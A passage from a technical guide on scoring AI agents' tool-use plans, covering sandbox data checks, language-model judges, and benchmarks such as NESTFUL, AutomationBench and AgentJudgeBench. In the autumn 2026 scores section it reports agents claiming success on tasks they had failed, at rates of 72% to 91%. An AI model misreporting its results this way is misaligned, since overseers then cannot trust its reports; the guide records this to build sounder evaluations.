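The reference has five dependencies, including the order-only one. The correct plan with `find_room` first respects all five and scores 1.0 instead of 0.4. The skipped-lookup plan scores 0.6 because two dependencies begin with the missing call. Checking dependencies takes far less computation than listing every valid order.

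If the reference plan has several routes with different tools, the program should compare the plan with each route and keep the best score. It must not combine routes, because a plan that takes its first half from one route and its second half from another could then get full marks without being able to run. Arora and colleagues' library supports references with several routes.

Extra arguments need a separate rule. Accepting everything that the schema allows would have removed most of the disagreements over parameters in Verma and colleagues' study, but an extra argument can change what a call does. For instance, an optional `notify_all` on `update_event` might email everyone invited. A sensible rule is to accept an extra argument if it repeats the default value and have a person review the rest. Few would need review in AgentJudgeBench, where only 0.83% of the 186,654 calls had extra arguments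 and no missing ones. Giving all of those calls full marks raised the average parameter score from 90.5% to 91.0%.

Some benchmarks are designed to avoid alternative solutions. Ahn and colleagues left out tasks with more than one solution, and He and colleagues kept only one of several tools that do the same thing. This makes the scores more reliable, but the tests don't measure how a planner handles an ordinary catalogue in which tools overlap.

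No reference will include every good plan, so somebody should read a sample of the plans that didn't match and add any valid ones to the reference. The planner's earlier outputs then need rescoring too, or the new version will look better only because the reference has changed. On a large test set, running the unmatched plans and checking their results is quicker than reading them. Match rates and answer accuracy can differ widely. On NESTFUL, GPT-4o reproduced the reference sequence in 28% of cases but reached the right answer in 60%.

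## How to score a plan by running it

A plan that doesn't match its reference may still do what the user asked. A developer can find out by running it in a test environment and checking the result, which takes four steps:

1. Reset the environment. The program loads the same contacts, events, rooms and mailbox before every run, and sets the clock to Monday, 7 December 2026.
2. Resolve the output references, each just before the call that needs it.
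3. Run the calls in an order that respects the plan's dependencies.
4. Compare the outcome with the expected one.

In outline, the second and third steps look like this:

```
results = {}
for each call in the plan:
    replace every $id.field with results[id][field]
    stop if there is no such result or field
    results[this call's id] = run(tool, arguments)
    stop if the call returned an error
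```

A step-by-step planner makes its calls in the test environment as it goes, so the program only has to reset the environment and do the comparison. It compares the final answer if the user asked a question, or the stored data if the user asked for an action.

### The data check for the meeting

The program copies the data before and after the run and lists the differences:

```
pass if these are the only differences:
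  calendar   ev_907 starts at 2026-12-11T15:00
             ev_907 is in a room that was free at that time
  mailbox    one new sent message, to dana@example.com,
             with the day (Friday or 11 December)
             and the hour (3 pm or 15:00)
```

The check must confirm that only the requested changes were made. If it looked just for Dana's meeting and Dana's email, it would pass a plan that also moved somebody else's meeting. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for assistants that work with images. Its program takes snapshots of the data before and after the run and checks the differences against a list of expected changes.

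| Plan | Exact match | Data check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference plan | Pass | Pass |
| `find_room` first | Fail | Pass |
| A needless `search_directory` added | Fail | Pass |
| Skipped lookup, invented identifier rejected | Fail | Fail: nothing changed |
| Wrong lookup, where both systems use plain numbers | Fail | Fail: a stranger's meeting moved |
| A second `send_email` added | Fail | Fail: two new messages |
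| `send_email` before `update_event` | Fail | Pass |

The plan with the extra directory lookup fails exact match because it has six calls instead of five, but it passes the data check because a lookup doesn't change any data.

The last row shows a weakness in the check. If both calls succeed, the data ends up the same whichever ran first, so the check doesn't detect that the plan ignored the order-only dependency. A developer can catch this by running the plan again in a copy where `update_event` always returns an error and confirming that the plan sends no email.

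The starting data also has to include conditions that make wrong plans fail. If every room is free on Friday afternoon, a plan that invents a room number may pass. The test calendar should therefore have some rooms taken, and the contacts should include a stranger whose contact number matches Dana's employee number.

### What NESTFUL shows about the two methods

NESTFUL scores each plan both by comparing it with a reference sequence and by running it, so its results show how often the two methods disagree. Basu and colleagues built 1,861 tasks, each with a request, a list of tools, a reference sequence and the answer the sequence produces. Of these, 1,415 are mathematics word problems that need 5.1 calls on average. The other 446 use Python functions and need 2.1 on average.

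One problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. Its reference sequence has four calls:

```
var_0   square_area(arg_0 = 3.4)
var_1   divide(arg_0 = "$var_0.result$", arg_1 = 2)
var_2   divide(arg_0 = "$var_1.result$", arg_1 = "pi")
var_3   sqrt(arg_0 = "$var_2.result$")          -> 1.3564
```

Labels such as `var_1` are necessary because a plan may call the same tool twice, as this one does with `divide`.

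Basu and colleagues kept a mathematics problem only if running the reference gave the known answer. The Python tasks had no known answer, so they used the reference's output as the expected answer. For those tasks, running the reference shows that it works but not that it answers the request.

Full match is NESTFUL's name for exact match. A plan counts as a win if all its calls run and produce the expected answer. The original tests covered models from 2024 and early 2025. In September 2026, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, added newer ones. These scores are for prompts with three worked examples:

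| Model | Full match | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 65% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 68% |

The gap between the columns has shrunk from 32 points for GPT-4o to 26 for GPT-5.4, but it is still large. It has two possible explanations.

Basu and colleagues' main explanation is that models find other valid routes. For the poster, a plan could divide by pi first and then by 2, which gives the same answer even though two of the four calls no longer match. If they are right, exact match is too strict and the right-answer score is more accurate.

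The other explanation is that some models get the answer without using the tools properly. A model could square 3.4 itself and begin with `divide(11.56, 2)`. Basu and colleagues similarly found that when models worked step by step, the best ones sometimes did a tool's job from their own knowledge and still reached the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the right-answer score overstates how well models plan.

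They don't report how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The second matters most for arithmetic and general-knowledge tasks, and much less for tasks like moving a meeting. A developer can test for it by running the same plan in a second environment where the hidden values are different. If Dana's identifier there is "ct_733", a plan that uses `$c1.contact_id` still works, but one with "ct_481" written into it fails.

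Some published scores differ in the other direction, which is harder to explain. xLAM-8x22b matched 17% of the reference sequences completely but got only 6% of the answers right. The references all run and give the expected answer, so a plan that matches one exactly should too. The comparison may ignore a difference that matters when the calls run, such as a number written as a string.

Accuracy fell steeply as plans became more nested. The best four models got roughly 75% of the answers right when a task had a single data dependency, and far fewer when it had two or more. They also did worse when one call needed the results of two others, as `update_event` does, than when each call used the result of the one before it. Part of the drop may be due to subject matter, though, because the short tasks are mostly Python and the long ones mostly mathematics.

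Basu and colleagues also compared writing the whole plan at once with ReAct. The table gives the share of right answers:

| Model | Whole plan, one example | ReAct, no example | Whole plan, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 46% | 60% |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 16% | 7% | 25% |

AgentLM-13B, a model trained for agent tasks, got nothing right with either one example or ReAct. For the larger models, the difference between the first two columns reflects familiarity with the label notation more than which policy plans better. These models did better with ReAct, but a ReAct agent works with real values and doesn't need the unfamiliar notation. With two more examples of the notation, DeepSeek-V3 did much better writing the whole plan than it had with ReAct.

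Training on references doesn't necessarily solve the notation problem either. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained small models in a simulated world where references stood only for identifiers and addresses. On NESTFUL, where references stand for computed numbers, the models rarely used them. One trained version matched 0.1% of the sequences, up from 0.0% before training.

Retries help far more. Jin and colleagues built a system called HEART from four copies of Qwen3-8B, one of which checks each result and can trigger a new plan. With one worked example, HEART got 33% of the answers right without replanning and 75% with up to three replans. GPT-5.4 got 66% with one example, but it had no checker or retries, so HEART's higher score doesn't show that it writes better plans.

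### Where the calls run

NESTFUL's tools are plain functions that always return the same result for the same input. Real services can return different results over time, so a test that uses them has to account for that.

Calling the live services is the most realistic choice, but the calls have real effects, and a correct plan may fail on a later run because a service is down or its data has changed. StableToolBench avoids both problems by using stored and simulated responses. However, a simulated response may differ from what the real service would have returned, or may not reflect earlier calls. For example, a simulator could return "ok" for `update_event` and then show the meeting at its old time.

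A stateful sandbox, a small working copy of the services with its own database, keeps track of such changes. AppWorld, for example, has 457 APIs across nine simulated apps, which the agent calls by writing code. τ-Bench compares the final database with the expected one by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has included stateful tasks since its third version, and checks the simulated services' data after every turn. However, the Berkeley scores that Popescu and colleagues report come from the single-turn part, where the checker only compares written calls without running them.

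*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a larger sandbox for office work, based on customers of the automation company Zapier. It has 47 simulated apps and about 500 API endpoints, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The agent has to search for the endpoints it needs, and each search returns five candidates.

In one task, the agent must mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database has three companies with similar names, the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates, and the rule for choosing the team is in an email. Whether the agent passes depends on six conditions on the final data. Three require something to be present, such as a message to the executive team with the correct amount. The other three name teams that must not have received the notice, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone.

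Malay and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, tested how much planning matters by running agents in a sandbox with 512 tools and 164 database tables. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks. Giving agents plans written by people raised success by 14 to 35 percentage points, so planning was evidently a large part of the difficulty of those tasks.

A check of the final data doesn't show where a run went wrong. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) examines the intermediate results. Its benchmark has over 8,000 locally hosted APIs, backed by databases on 62 subjects. A program replays every call the agent made and checks whether the responses together contain all the information that the reference calls retrieve, so a different sequence of calls can pass. If the comparison is inconclusive, a language model decides. A model also grades the final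 answer. For tasks that forbid certain sources, a program then checks that the agent didn't use them.

Here is how many of GPT-5.5's attempts were still correct after each stage, on tasks where one call to a specialised endpoint was enough and on tasks that combined general tools such as filters:

| Still correct after checking | Specialised endpoints | General tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 92.8% | 86.6% |
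| Argument names | 92.6% | 83.3% |
| Argument values | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Final answer | 70.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.5 often gave a wrong answer even when all its calls were right, because it misread a long response or added something that no tool had returned. Someone scoring only the answers would blame the plan for these failures. The replay can also overrate a plan, because an agent that downloads far more than it needs will still retrieve everything in the reference.

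*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scores agents on live services without relying on a fixed answer. One of its 101 tasks is to list the five newest unresolved issues in a busy software project. The correct list changes from day to day, so the researchers run two agents at the same time. GPT-4.1 follows a reference plan that people have checked, while the agent under test gets only the request and a set of 76 to 125 tools. A judge then compares the two results. Researchers spent about 120 hours correcting the reference plans. GPT-5, the best model in 2025, completed 58.42% of the tasks overall and 39.02% of the hard ones.

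For the meeting with Dana, the choice of environment would have these consequences:

| Environment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Live services | The plan moves a real meeting and emails the real Dana |
| Simulated responses | The calls return "ok", but there may be no calendar to inspect |
| Stateful sandbox | A test calendar and mailbox change, and the program inspects them |
| Replay of the calls | The lookups are easy to compare, but `update_event` returns only "ok" |
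| Reference plan alongside | Both plans move the meeting and send an email, so each needs its own account |

The sandbox is the best choice here. Replay also helps find the first wrong lookup, provided the program resets the data before replaying calls that change it.

### Checkers that pass an empty run

A data check can give the wrong result. In τ-Bench, the best-known case, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In one task, a customer wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, so the check also passes an agent that stops immediately.

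*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the fault still there a year later. It fed invented runs to τ-Bench's released scoring code, and an empty run passed five of the 115 retail tasks. The code did work when there was something to check, since a passing run's score fell to 0 when one value it wrote to the database was made wrong.

The same probe found that the software around the model affects the score. τ-Bench has four interfaces for connecting a model. One of them executes only the first call if the model writes several in one turn. In the meeting example, if a model wrote `search_contacts` and `find_room` together, this interface would drop the second call without notifying the model. It also ends the task if a call contains malformed JSON, while another interface lets the task continue.

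Some faults are simpler. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an assistant that was supposed to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading the file. The software's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, yet the scoring code gave it full marks. The fix is to score only submissions that pass the validity check. In another case, the demonstration file for one τ-Bench agent contained examples from the test itself. Princeton removed that agent's results in December 2025, according to its leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

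Checkers can also be too strict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, broken code for locating parts of web pages made agents' performance in Chrome look 28% lower than it was. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites eight other OSWorld solutions that took valid routes the checkers did not recognize. It recommends testing every checker with cases that should pass and cases that should fail.

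The plans in this section's first table are a good start for the meeting. The reference plan and its reordered version have to pass, and the faulty plans have to fail. An empty run has to fail on every task, so when the right outcome is a refusal or a question, the scorer has to check the agent's reply as well as the data.

### Scores in autumn 2026

AutomationBench shows how quickly such scores can go out of date. In April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). In late November, the top score on Zapier's leaderboard was 56.32%. The benchmark has a revised version number since then, so the tasks may not be exactly the same. These are the leaders in each field:

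| Field | Best model | Score | Next model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 58.97% | Gemini 4 Argon | 58.12% |
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.00% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64.00% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.00% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.00% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.00% | Gemini 4 Argon | 45.00% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.00% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.00% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.33% | Gemini 4 Argon | 39.17% |

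A task counts as passed only if every condition on the final data holds. The program ignores the agent's reply, which can be wrong. In one analysis, Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it had failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

Safety measures make some entries harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but its safety classifier blocked steps in about 40% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 completed those steps. Zapier therefore leaves this entry out of the comparison by field.

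A second leaderboard for the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, has much higher scores, with Gemini 4 Neon leading at 79.3%. It gives partial credit by measuring the share of each task's objectives that the model completed without breaking a rule. When rule violations don't count, the best models complete 94% of the objectives. Only Zapier's score is the share of jobs that were fully completed. The number of violations alone is a poor measure because a model that does little will break few rules, and the model with the fewest violations is Gemma 3 27B, which is small and old.

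The best models also fail many tasks on other stateful tests. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, a customer-service test from the τ-Bench team, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. On Ma and colleagues' 258 tasks with images, no model reached 50% in August 2026. Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, leads Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*.

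### Repeated runs

An agent that moves the meeting correctly once may not do so the next time, because models choose their words partly at random. Two measures describe this. Pass^k is the chance that all of `k` runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If a planner succeeds 80% of the time and its runs are independent, then for four runs:

```
pass^4 = 0.8^4      = 0.41
pass@4 = 1 - 0.2^4  = 0.998
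```

The first number is the one that matters for an assistant that acts on someone's calendar. The second is useful when a person or program can pick the good attempt before anything takes effect.

To estimate them from `n` runs of each task, of which `c` succeed, one averages these values over all tasks:

```
pass^k:  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k:  1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose `b` things from `a`. For example, if three of a task's four runs succeed, then three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.5 to pass^2.

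The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^4 for a whole test set, because some tasks are harder than others. A planner that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 0.80, not 0.41. Real systems fall in between. These are Jin and colleagues' results for the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, τ-Bench's successor:

| System | Pass^1 | Pass^4 | Pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard |
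|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| HEART | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

HEART is only slightly better than Claude on a single run but clearly more consistent across repeated runs. Jin and colleagues describe pass^k as success within `k` rounds of interaction, but that can't be right, because their scores fall as `k` rises and extra rounds could only raise them. The falling scores fit the usual definition, which is success on all `k` runs.

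The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which tests data analysis, Inkling 2 Small has the best score for a single attempt, at 71.3%. Inkling 2 Mini leads when one success in five attempts is enough, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads, at 62.5%, when all five must succeed.

### Sampling error

A test set is also only a sample of the requests that users might make. For a score `p` on `n` tasks, the usual 95% margin is:

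```
1.96 * sqrt(p * (1 - p) / n)

60% on 233 tasks:  1.96 * sqrt(0.6 * 0.4 / 233) = 0.063
```

A planner that gets 60% on 233 tasks, the size of DisasterBench, could plausibly have a true rate from 54% to 66%. Running each task four times reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from having only 233 tasks, so the 932 runs give a less precise estimate than 932 different tasks would.

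People easily confuse variation between runs with sampling error from the choice of tasks. Zapier reports that repeated runs on AutomationBench usually differ by no more than 1%, but with the 657 tasks in its private test set, the sampling margin for a score of 56% is about 3.8 points. The margins are larger for single fields such as sales. The sales scores are consistent with a set of 117 tasks, of which Gemini 4 Neon would have completed 69 and Gemini 4 Argon 68, so their order in the table would depend on one task.

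When two planners run on the same tasks, it is better to look at the tasks that only one of them solves than at the gap between their scores. Suppose planner A solves 20 tasks that B fails, B solves 10 that A fails, and they get the same result on the other 203. A's score is 4.3 percentage points higher. If the planners were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence that A is better.

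### Cost and number of calls

Two planners with similar scores can use very different numbers of steps and tokens. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (June 2026) also reported results for APEX-Agents, a test of professional office work. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% (±3.9 points) and Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% (±4.1). Fable 5 averaged 22.6 steps per task, against Gemini's 59.4, and used 70% fewer tokens.

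Token counts are a poor measure of price when the models differ. On the τ²-Bench retail tasks, HEART used about three times as many tokens as Claude 4.6 Sonnet (21,684 against 7,153) but cost 1.5 cents per task, compared with 10.7 cents for Sonnet, because it runs on a small model. HEART was slower, taking 18.7 seconds against Sonnet's 14.1.

The most useful figure is often the cost of each completed task, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. On AutomationBench, the top two entries compare like this:

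```
first:   $1.69 / 0.5632 = $3.00 per completed task
second:  $0.88 / 0.5434 = $1.62 per completed task
```

The first costs nearly twice as much and is two points more accurate. This calculation leaves out the cost of repairing failures, which may be much higher than either figure if the agent has emailed the wrong customer.

A low call count can mean that an agent gave up. In LiveMCP-101, the Llama models made few calls because they often quit early, while the Qwen models made many without getting much further. Call counts are most informative for runs that succeed. A developer should also count calls that only read data separately from calls that change it. The meeting plan with the needless `search_directory` call passes the data check, like the reference plan, and only its read count, four instead of three, reveals the extra call.

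## How to score a plan with a language-model judge

A developer can have another language model, called a judge, grade a plan or its run. This is useful when the developer has neither a reference plan nor a safe place to run the plan. Live requests have no reference because nobody knew what the user would ask, and some services have no test copy, so running the plan would email the real Dana. A judge can also help when the developer has both a reference and a sandbox, because a program may misread free text such as the email to Dana.

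A judge costs more to run than a program and can give different verdicts on the same plan. A program should therefore check tool names, argument types and output references first, and the judge should assess only what those checks can't settle.

### What to show the judge

| Input | What the judge can check with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Request and today's date | Whether the plan covers everything the user asked for | A vague request has several readings |
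| Tool schemas | What each parameter needs | Short descriptions may not say which identifier a tool takes |
| Plan | Where each value should come from | A wrong plan can look orderly |
| Reference plan | Missing steps and wrong tools | The judge may reject a good alternative |
| Run record | What the tools returned | "ok" can hide a change to the wrong meeting |
| Data changes | What the run actually did | They don't show which call caused a mistake |

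Because agents often report success after failing, Ma and colleagues tell their judge to trust tool results, data changes and images, and to disregard the agent's claims. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule that a tool call doesn't count if the agent only talks about it.

### A rubric that asks for sources

A judge asked whether a plan is good may simply answer that it looks sensible. It is better to ask where every argument comes from, because that question has a checkable answer. Here is a rubric for the meeting request:

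```
You will see a request, today's date, the tool schemas and a plan.

1. List every argument of every call. Give its source: words in the
   request, the date, a default, or a field of an earlier call.
   If it has no source, write NONE.
2. For each value taken from an earlier call, say what the field
   identifies and what the parameter needs. Write MATCH, MISMATCH
   or UNCLEAR.
3. List each thing the user asked for and the call that does it.
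4. List any change to data that the user did not ask for.
5. List the calls that must wait for another call to succeed.
   Does the plan make them wait?

FAIL         a NONE or MISMATCH, a missing action, an unwanted
             change, or a missing wait
CANNOT TELL  nothing above, but at least one UNCLEAR
PASS         otherwise
```

The first two questions separate the reference plan from the two faulty ones:

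| Argument | Reference plan | Skipped lookup | Wrong lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attendee_id` | `contact_id` from `search_contacts`: MATCH | "dana_reyes": NONE | `employee_id` from `search_directory`: MISMATCH |
| `to` | `email` from `search_contacts`: MATCH | "dana.reyes@example.com": NONE | `email` from `search_directory`: MATCH |
| `start` | "Friday at 3 pm" and today's date | The same | The same |

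A program can check the answers to the first question by looking for the quoted words in the request and the named fields in the schemas. The second question needs judgement. `list_events` finds "the meeting with a contact", so a careful judge should reject an employee number. If the description were only "Find a meeting", the judge should answer UNCLEAR, and the developer should fix the description.

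### Before the run or after it

A judge that reads the plan before it runs can stop a bad call, but it doesn't yet have facts such as whether a room is free or whether Dana has two meetings. After the run, the judge has those facts but can't stop the email, which has already been sent.

The mistake in the wrong-lookup plan is easier to see before the plan runs, because the plan passes `$w1.employee_id` to `attendee_id`. If both systems use plain numbers as IDs, the record of the run looks normal, and the judge would need the data changes, including whose meeting moved, to be sure that something went wrong.

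Ma and colleagues score finished runs on five pass-or-fail criteria: whether the agent did the main task, followed every detail, used tools validly, changed nothing else and gave correct information. A run must pass all five, which is much stricter than measuring how close the final data came to the expected data. Of the GPT-5.4 runs that scored at least 0.8 for closeness, the judge failed 52%, mostly because the agent missed details, gave wrong information or made extra changes.

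Chong and colleagues break a task into subgoals instead and ask the judge about one at a time. For the meeting, these could be:

- The agent finds Dana's contact identifier.
- Dana's meeting is on Friday 11 December at 3 pm, in a free room.
- After the meeting has moved, Dana gets an email with the new time.

The judge is asked several times whether the run achieved each subgoal, and the majority answer is used. The run's score is the share of subgoals it achieved. The results for each subgoal show where a run fell short, but the lists contain only events that must happen. If the agent emailed Dana twice, it would still achieve all three subgoals above. A list for an assistant that changes data should therefore also include events that must not happen.

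### What AgentJudgeBench measured

The largest of these tests of judges, AgentJudgeBench (August 2026), covers plans before they run. Verma and colleagues generated 3,808 tasks from 15 business fields, each with 8 to 19 tools and a reference plan of two to five calls. They wrote an easy, a medium and a hard version of every request, making the wording vaguer each time but keeping the reference plan. Five models then wrote plans, and six others or the same ones judged them:

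| Planners | Judges |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QwQ-32B |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| | GPT-5.4 |

Each judge scored a plan's tools, parameter names, order and coverage of the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference plan and once without it. That produced 321,648 pairs of judgements. A program had already scored the same four things by comparing the plan with the reference, and the study measured how closely the judge agreed with the program:

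```
agreement = average over the four scores of
            1 - |judge's score - program's score|
```

If the program gives a plan 0.67 for order and the judge gives it 1, their agreement on that score is 0.67.

Agreement fell from easy to medium to hard requests for all 30 combinations of planner and judge, and it fell about one and a half times as fast without the reference. These are the results for QwQ-32B judging Llama-3.3-70B's plans, with one row added for comparison:

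| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reference | 96.6% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Without the reference | 95.6% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| A judge that always gives full marks | 96.1% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

The last row follows from the formula. If a judge always gives 1, its agreement with the program equals the program's average score for the planner, which the study also reports. Without the reference, QwQ did no better on these plans than a judge that gives every plan a 1. Its agreement fell on hard requests mostly because Llama wrote worse plans for them.

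The same comparison helps explain the study's best-known result. Verma and colleagues report that, on hard requests without a reference, all six judges end up in a narrow band of 77% to 82%, whatever their size. The detailed results are less uniform:

| Planner, hard requests | Always full marks | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |
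| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |

The whole range falls within the band only for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. Llama-3.1-8B comes close, SmolLM3-3B is well below the band, and Llama-3.3-70B is above it. The judges' agreement depends more on which model wrote the plan than on which model judged it. The judges clearly beat the full-marks judge on GPT-5.4's and SmolLM3-3B's plans, so they were detecting some faults, but they did no better than it on the best-scoring planner's plans.

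The prompt is partly responsible. When judges had no reference, it included the instruction that scores "MUST default to 1.0 unless a clear structural violation exists". Changing the default to 0.5 raised average agreement by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B's, but by one point or less for the other three planners. A developer grading a weak planner should not tell the judge to assume that plans are right.

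The judges agreed only moderately. With the reference, pairs of judges gave the same score 79.1% of the time on average, and their average κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.42. The closest pair, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, had a κ of 0.61, and the furthest apart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, had 0.23. About 95% of the disagreements in these two pairs involved a score of 0.5, so the judges evidently applied "partly right" differently. Without the reference, identical scores rose to 92.6%, mainly because nearly all the judges gave full marks. Averaging all six judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, because the judges tended to miss the same faults.

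Several settings that developers often adjust made little difference:

| Change | Largest effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Temperature (how randomly the judge picks its words), two pairings | 0.6 points |
| Letting QwQ-32B reason before answering, 24 comparisons | 0.3 points |
| Separate instructions for each score instead of a free-form prompt | 6.5 points |

Even the last effect was unreliable. In a second pairing of judge and planner, the detailed instructions helped by 3.9 points on easy requests and hurt by 0.8 on hard ones. The result for reasoning may not carry over to a rubric about sources, because these judges had little to reason about. Their prompt told them to ignore argument values and accept placeholders, so a judge that followed it could give `attendee_id = "dana_reyes"` full marks.

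### When the reference makes the judge worse

Seeing the reference helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on average. But it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. To find out why, Verma and colleagues gave two judges a reference plan from an unrelated task:

| Judge and requests | No reference | Right reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
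| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 92.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B, easy | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B, medium | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

They conclude that Gemini anchors on the reference, giving it too much weight whatever it contains, while QwQ ignores an incoherent one. The test does show that a reference makes Gemini's verdicts worse. But anchoring in the usual sense should have done far more damage, because a judge that compared a plan with an unrelated one would have marked nearly every tool wrong. Perhaps having any reference at all made Gemini grade differently. Another reason for caution is that the figures for the right reference differ from the main results for the same judges and planner (84.6% here against 87.5% for QwQ on hard requests).

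In one published example, a user asked whether a cloud bill would exceed the budget, and the plan's first call used a predicted trend that no earlier call had produced. When Gemini judged the plan with the reference, it gave the order of the calls full marks because the two tools were "independent". Without the reference, it detected that the input had no source. A judge should therefore answer the questions about sources before it receives any reference, then use the reference to look for missing steps.

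### Why agreement with a program isn't accuracy

AgentJudgeBench's program marks down valid reorderings, as in the card-payment plan described earlier. QwQ correctly gave that plan full marks for order, which lowered its agreement with the program. The judges' three-step scale also prevents perfect agreement. If a plan leaves out the last of three calls, the program gives its order 0.67, but the closest score a judge can give is 0.5.

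Some of the hard requests may not match their references. One of three models used to check the rewriting classified 22% of the hard versions in a sample as no longer requiring the same tools.

Verma and colleagues also compared the judges' scores on 120 hard plans with the program's scores as corrected by one person. GPT-OSS-120B came first with 79.4%, and QwQ fell from first place to third. This ranking is doubtful because the person disagreed with only 35 of 480 scores. Changing those could move a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, yet four of the six judges moved by more.

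### Agreement with people

ToolLLM used ChatGPT to grade finished runs. Verma and colleagues report that ChatGPT's verdicts agreed with people's 87.1% of the time. Chong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge one subgoal at a time and found high agreement with a human rater.

Ma and colleagues describe their human study in more detail. Three experts independently labelled 100 finished runs as passes or failures. They saw the same instructions, criteria and data changes as the judge but not its verdicts. They agreed well with each other (κ = 0.78), and their majority passed 44 runs and failed 56. Four judges compared with that majority as follows:

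| Judge | Agreement | κ | Bad runs passed, of 56 | Good runs failed, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

Qwen and Claude have nearly the same agreement scores but make opposite mistakes. A developer who lets the judge approve plans automatically would want Claude, which rarely passes a bad run. Someone searching many failures for real faults might prefer Qwen, which raises fewer false alarms.

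The agreement figures for ToolLLM's judge (87.1%), Claude (86%) and AgentJudgeBench's judges (around 80%) don't show which judge is better, because they were measured differently. Verma and colleagues' figure measures agreement with a program and gives credit for near misses on a scale. The other two count verdicts that match people's. The judges in Ma and colleagues' study also received written completion criteria, which live requests don't include.

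The share of good runs matters too. Ma and colleagues used a second judge to decide whether the simulated user had behaved properly. It agreed with a human annotator on 77% of runs, which sounds respectable, but κ was only 0.14:

```
κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

agent judge   chance = 0.44*0.34 + 0.56*0.66 = 0.519
              κ = (0.86 - 0.519) / (1 - 0.519) = 0.71

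user judge    chance = 0.90*0.79 + 0.10*0.21 = 0.732
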